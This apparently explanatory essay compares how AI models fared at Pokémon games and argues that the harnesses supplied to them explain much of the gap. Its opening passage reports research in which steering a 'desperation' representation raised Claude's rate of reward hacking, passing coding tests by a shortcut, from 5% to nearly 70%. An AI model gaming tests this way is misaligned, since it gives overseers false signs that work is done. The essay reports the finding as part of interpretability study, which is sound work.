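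The better evidence about decisions comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity on its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction representing that emotion, which they could add to the network's activity while the model worked on something else.

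They first tested this on preferences. Claude chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and they used its choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" direction to an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also found that such directions affect how often Claude reward hacks, which in coding means passing the tests by a shortcut without solving the problem. According to *The Method Actors*, a commentary on the research, the "desperation" direction could push the rate from 5% to nearly 70%. Anthropic suggested that strengthening representations of calm could make Claude less likely to write code that reward hacks.

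This is good evidence that an internal representation of an emotion can change what a model does as well as how it writes. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a user's cheerful message about a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, and the "terrified" representation became more active. A falling health figure in the RAM data might conceivably have the same effect in Gemini.

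The Claude results also suggest that the loop and the internal state may be linked. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the network's activity. The emotion representations reflected the current or upcoming phrase, and the model could keep track of an emotion only by attending to earlier text. If Gemini works in a similar way, repeated statements about healing could keep reactivating the state that produced them, and deleting those statements might end both the loop and the state.

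Generalizing from Claude to Gemini is still a large step, because the researchers amplified the emotion artificially, and taking a shortcut is a different failure from forgetting a tool. The tendency also seems to depend on training. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways to provoke the same frustration in Gemma 4 and failed.

A direct test would be fairly simple, because an emulator can restart a game from a saved moment. Someone could run Gemini many times from the same position with a weak party, keeping the repeated statements in the context in some runs and deleting them or replacing them with equally repetitive neutral ones in others. They could then compare how often the model called the pathfinder.

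## What the comparison with Claude Plays Pokémon shows

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs Claude Plays Pokémon, the stream that inspired Zhang's. It began in February 2025, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length before acting. According to TechRadar, Anthropic used Pokémon Red to demonstrate this "extended thinking" and the model's training as an agent. In Anthropic's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions. Its predecessor, which lacked extended thinking, never left the starting location, according to *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026).

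Claude's public stream went less well. Julian Bradshaw, who followed it closely, wrote in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. By mid-April, Claude's third public attempt had used about 215,000 actions and still had three badges. Gemini had five after about 68,000 actions, and it finished the game two weeks later. Gemini's count leaves out roughly the first 48 hours, but at run 1's average pace those hours would add only about 6,000 actions, so Gemini had still used roughly a third as many as Claude.

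### Two different harnesses

The two models were not doing the same task, however, because their harnesses gave them different information and tools.

| | Claude Plays Pokémon, early 2025 | GPP, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Overlay showing which tiles are walkable | Grid |
| Text from the game's memory | Location, party, walkable tiles | Position, party, type of each explored tile |
| Map beyond the screen | None | Explored map |
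| Navigation | Automatic tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Pathfinder, which plans routes across explored areas |
| Memory | Summaries and a knowledge base that Claude edits | Summaries and a list of goals |
| Critic | "Critique Claude" | Guidance Gemini |
| Puzzle helper | None | Boulder puzzle strategist |

Claude's one clear advantage was its navigation tool. Claude named a tile and ordinary software walked the player there, whereas Gemini had to plan its own route or call the pathfinder. Bradshaw, who compared the two models in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (April 2025), thought Claude's tool was arguably better. A commenter on that piece disagreed because the tool reached only tiles on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around anything larger. The commenter added that a model that spends all day in a maze may forget its plan before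 it gets out. Gemini's pathfinder was probably more useful, at least in mazes.

One obstacle shows how hard it is to divide the credit. In the spring of 2025 Claude was stuck around Mount Moon because it had to cut down a tree to move on and couldn't tell that tree from ordinary ones. *Research Notes*, an account of independent trials by an anonymous friend of Bradshaw's, reports that Claude got lost in the cave, used Dig to return to the start and tried again more than 100 times. The friend suspected that Gemini was ahead only because it could see the tree, but hadn't tested this. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post from May 2026, says instead that Gemini had memorised where the tree was. Gemini may also simply have been told, since GPP's explored map labelled trees that Cut removes. Gemini played about as well when Zhang took the images away, so eyesight is probably the weakest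 of the three explanations.

Zhang never presented the streams as a fair contest. He warned viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark, and he wrote on his Gemini Plays Pokemon page that Claude's framework had "many shortcomings", so he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with "the right tools". By his own account, he set out to improve on Claude's harness, so he should have expected a better result even with an equally good model.

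Bradshaw concluded that nobody could tell which model was better at Pokémon. He cited luck as well as the harnesses. Claude's time in Mount Moon varied wildly between attempts, and Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed. He estimated that a rigorous comparison would require at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and new models would be out by then. One commenter called this a straw man, since nobody at Google had claimed that the test was rigorous. Nobody there had said so explicitly, and Kilpatrick did mention the harness, but publishing two models' badge counts together encourages people to compare the models.

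The two models also made some of the same mistakes. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes Claude deliberately letting its whole party faint to escape from Mount Moon, much like Gemini's "black-out" strategy. Claude woke up in a nearby Pokémon Center, wrongly concluded that it had gotten through the cave, and deleted its notes on Mount Moon.

### Different models in the same harness

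Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.5 Flash inside GPP and found that Flash, the weaker model, did much worse with the same help. That comparison doesn't show how well Claude would do. The best early evidence on Claude is the trial in *Research Notes*, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red.

The trial used a basic version of the Claude harness that Hershey had released, with added coordinates, labels the model could attach to places, colours marking blocked and open tiles, and a critic. Even so, all three models usually began by walking confidently to the bed or a plant in the opening room, mistaking it for the staircase, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions.

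Gemini was somewhat better than Claude at recognising exits and Pokémon Centers. Claude was better at recognising when its own earlier output was nonsense. The o3 model had the most impressive opening, once going straight to the stairs, but it persisted in its mistakes longest. It mistook one building for a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, which cost about $100. The author ranked Gemini slightly above Claude because of Claude's poor vision, but was "not convinced" that Gemini was meaningfully better in the same harness.

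This is one person's impression of the early game, without counts of successes, and the harness kept changing during the trial. The harness also wasn't quite identical for each model, because o3 didn't reliably read tool results and the author had to send it that information as a user message. Still, the trial compared Gemini and Claude directly, and the gap between them was far smaller than the gap between the streams. Most of Gemini's lead over Claude in spring 2025 therefore probably came from the harness, although GPP's harness only worked well with a model about as good as 2.5 Pro.

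Zhang's race between Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal covered much more of a game. Quantum Zeitgeist reported the totals:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Badges when Gemini 3 Pro finished | 16 | 4 |
| Time to finish | 17 days | 69 days (projected) |
| Tokens to finish | 1.88 billion | more than 15 billion (projected) |

AIgazine's *Gemini 3 Pro Beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 Turns* says that 2.5 Pro also finished, after 42,108 turns. That conflicts with the four badges in Quantum Zeitgeist's account, which fits better with the 16,403 turns that 2.5 Pro needed for the Fog Badge alone.

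Gemini 3 Pro didn't lose a battle, according to Quantum Zeitgeist, and it got more information from the screenshots than 2.5 Pro had in Pokémon Blue. In the eighth gym, the RAM data didn't show which boulders had fallen, so it checked the screenshot and escaped a loop. It also estimated opponents' health from the screen.

A Hacker News reader estimated the cost at $22,560 by pricing every token as output. This is surely too high. The run averaged about 78,000 tokens per turn, most of which must have been input context, and AI companies charge less for input than for output.

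Other readers objected that one run per model is weak evidence, and that Google might have trained the newer model on Pokémon after Pichai publicised the first win. The first objection matters less when the gap is this wide. The second is harder to answer, because either better general reasoning or training on Pokémon would produce a faster run.

For the race, Zhang again told the models not to rely on their training data, as he had in run 2 with the instruction to play as a newcomer. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* reports that the model failed to apply the solution to a shutter puzzle in the game, but usually gave the right solution when Zhang asked about it in a separate chat. He took this as a sign that the instruction was working. It may have been, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had misused the Full Heal in the same way, and a model far into a long game may fail to recall what it can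 easily say in a short conversation.

### The PokeAgent Challenge

By 2026 several models had finished Pokémon games, but the results were still hard to compare, partly because, as Karten and colleagues point out in the PokeAgent paper, the projects have no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. One step might be a single button press or a long sequence of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed Red in 6,470 steps and Gemini took 36,801 actions in run 2, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5 was nearly six times as efficient. GPT-5 also had different help, including a notepad, a goal tracker and a map it built for itself. The streams all paused the game while the model reasoned, so slow models were not penalized.

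The paper describes each system along five dimensions: what the model receives about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its decisions, and any extra training. Researchers can then change the model while keeping the harness the same, or the reverse. The test covers the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader, and is divided into 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so time spent reasoning counts.

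| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the competition winner (trained networks) | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model during play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest, an entry using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
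| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Both the model and the harness clearly matter. In the organisers' harness, changing the model from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the run several times longer. Yet the Deepest team beat Gemini 3 Flash's average by 20 minutes with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had struggled in GPP. Deepest's harness included route-finding code and a guidebook on where to go and which Pokémon to choose. The 20-minute difference means little because it compares one team's entry with an average, but a good harness evidently made up for an older model.

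Without a harness, the models completed "effectively 0%" of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in dialogue. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI did better at first because they had the game's map and a route-finding tool, but they lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions.

A shared harness can still favour some models over others, because developers tune it while watching particular models. For example, o3's trouble with tool results shows that a format that suits one model can handicap another. Claude's long times may also partly reflect slow responses, which the streams would not have penalised.

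The paper wrongly says that the streams lacked any explicit mechanism for evaluating the model's decisions, and it presents the organisers' own critic as the key difference. Claude Plays Pokémon had Critique Claude by April 2025, and Zhang's page described Guidance Gemini in June, before the competition opened in July.

### Claude finishes, with less help

Claude took another year to complete Red. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes the last three attempts. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., where it ignored the Card Key on the floor, and another 112,000 in the mansion on Cinnabar Island. It then reached Victory Road but couldn't see the switches where the boulders had to go. Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026.

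One viewer disputed that poor vision was the problem. The viewer said Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked unusual but dismissed it as decoration, even though an odd-looking tile should have been the obvious place to push a boulder. It once made a note of what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. If that's right, Claude failed because of its reasoning and memory as much as its vision.

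The harness also changed. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and he let the model queue more button presses per step. He had also removed Critique Claude, the visual hints and some general advice. Opus 4.7 had more help in some ways and less in others, so its step counts are hard to compare with those of earlier Claudes. It was also lucky to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move earlier Claudes had used to leave caves they had only half solved.

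*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argued in early 2026 that Claude's stream was the best test of progress in language models, because other projects gave their models much more help. This was a good argument against runs 1 and 2, but it soon weakened. About two months before Claude's win, GPP finished Blue again with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's. Zhang had removed the map, the pathfinder, the boulder puzzle strategist and the labels showing where the player could walk, although Gemini could still write code to find routes. Gemini won without most of the help that had made the 2025 comparison unfair, but the project had a year of newer models to draw on, so the win doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have managed it.

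*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 launch page for two versions of a new model, says that Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed*, the 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model received only screenshots, with no map, navigation aids or other information from the game. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), a blogger called qingze describes how they tried to reproduce that run with a harness of about 800 lines. The harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the model summarised its recent history. It played a Chinese translation of FireRed and won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

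A harness that relies on "vision alone" takes away the developer's help, but the model still has whatever it remembers from training. The logs show that it wrote down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, even though the prompt told it not to trust its memory of Pokémon.

qingze considered the rest of the game a matter of budget. That seems too confident, since the places that held up earlier Claudes for months all come well after the first badge. The evidence that Fable 5 can get through them is Anthropic's own run, which its launch page shows in a time-lapse video.

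*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares recent models under more controlled conditions, though again only on the opening. On Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 got no further than receiving the Pokédex, an early errand. The human record is about 40,435 frames. A test that measured only whether a model reached the badge would give the three successful models the same score.

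### How far a harness can carry a cheap model

Jev, which completed Pokémon Red in September 2026, is close to the opposite of the vision-only run. It is a small decision model, not a language model, and it picks from a list of options. Its developer, Christian Mathiesen, supplied the options, route-finding and a guide to the game. Jev finished in under a week, making 16,150 decisions for a total of $1.65, or about a hundredth of a cent each.

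In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen openly says that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". (The page also advertises his company's software, which guides users through other companies' products.) Claude Opus 5 also coached Jev through its dead ends, according to the headline of *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026). The $1.65 figure presumably excludes that coaching.

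Jev matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on completion and made fewer than half as many decisions as Gemini took actions in run 2. But Gemini had to choose its own destinations and routes, while Jev's harness provided both.
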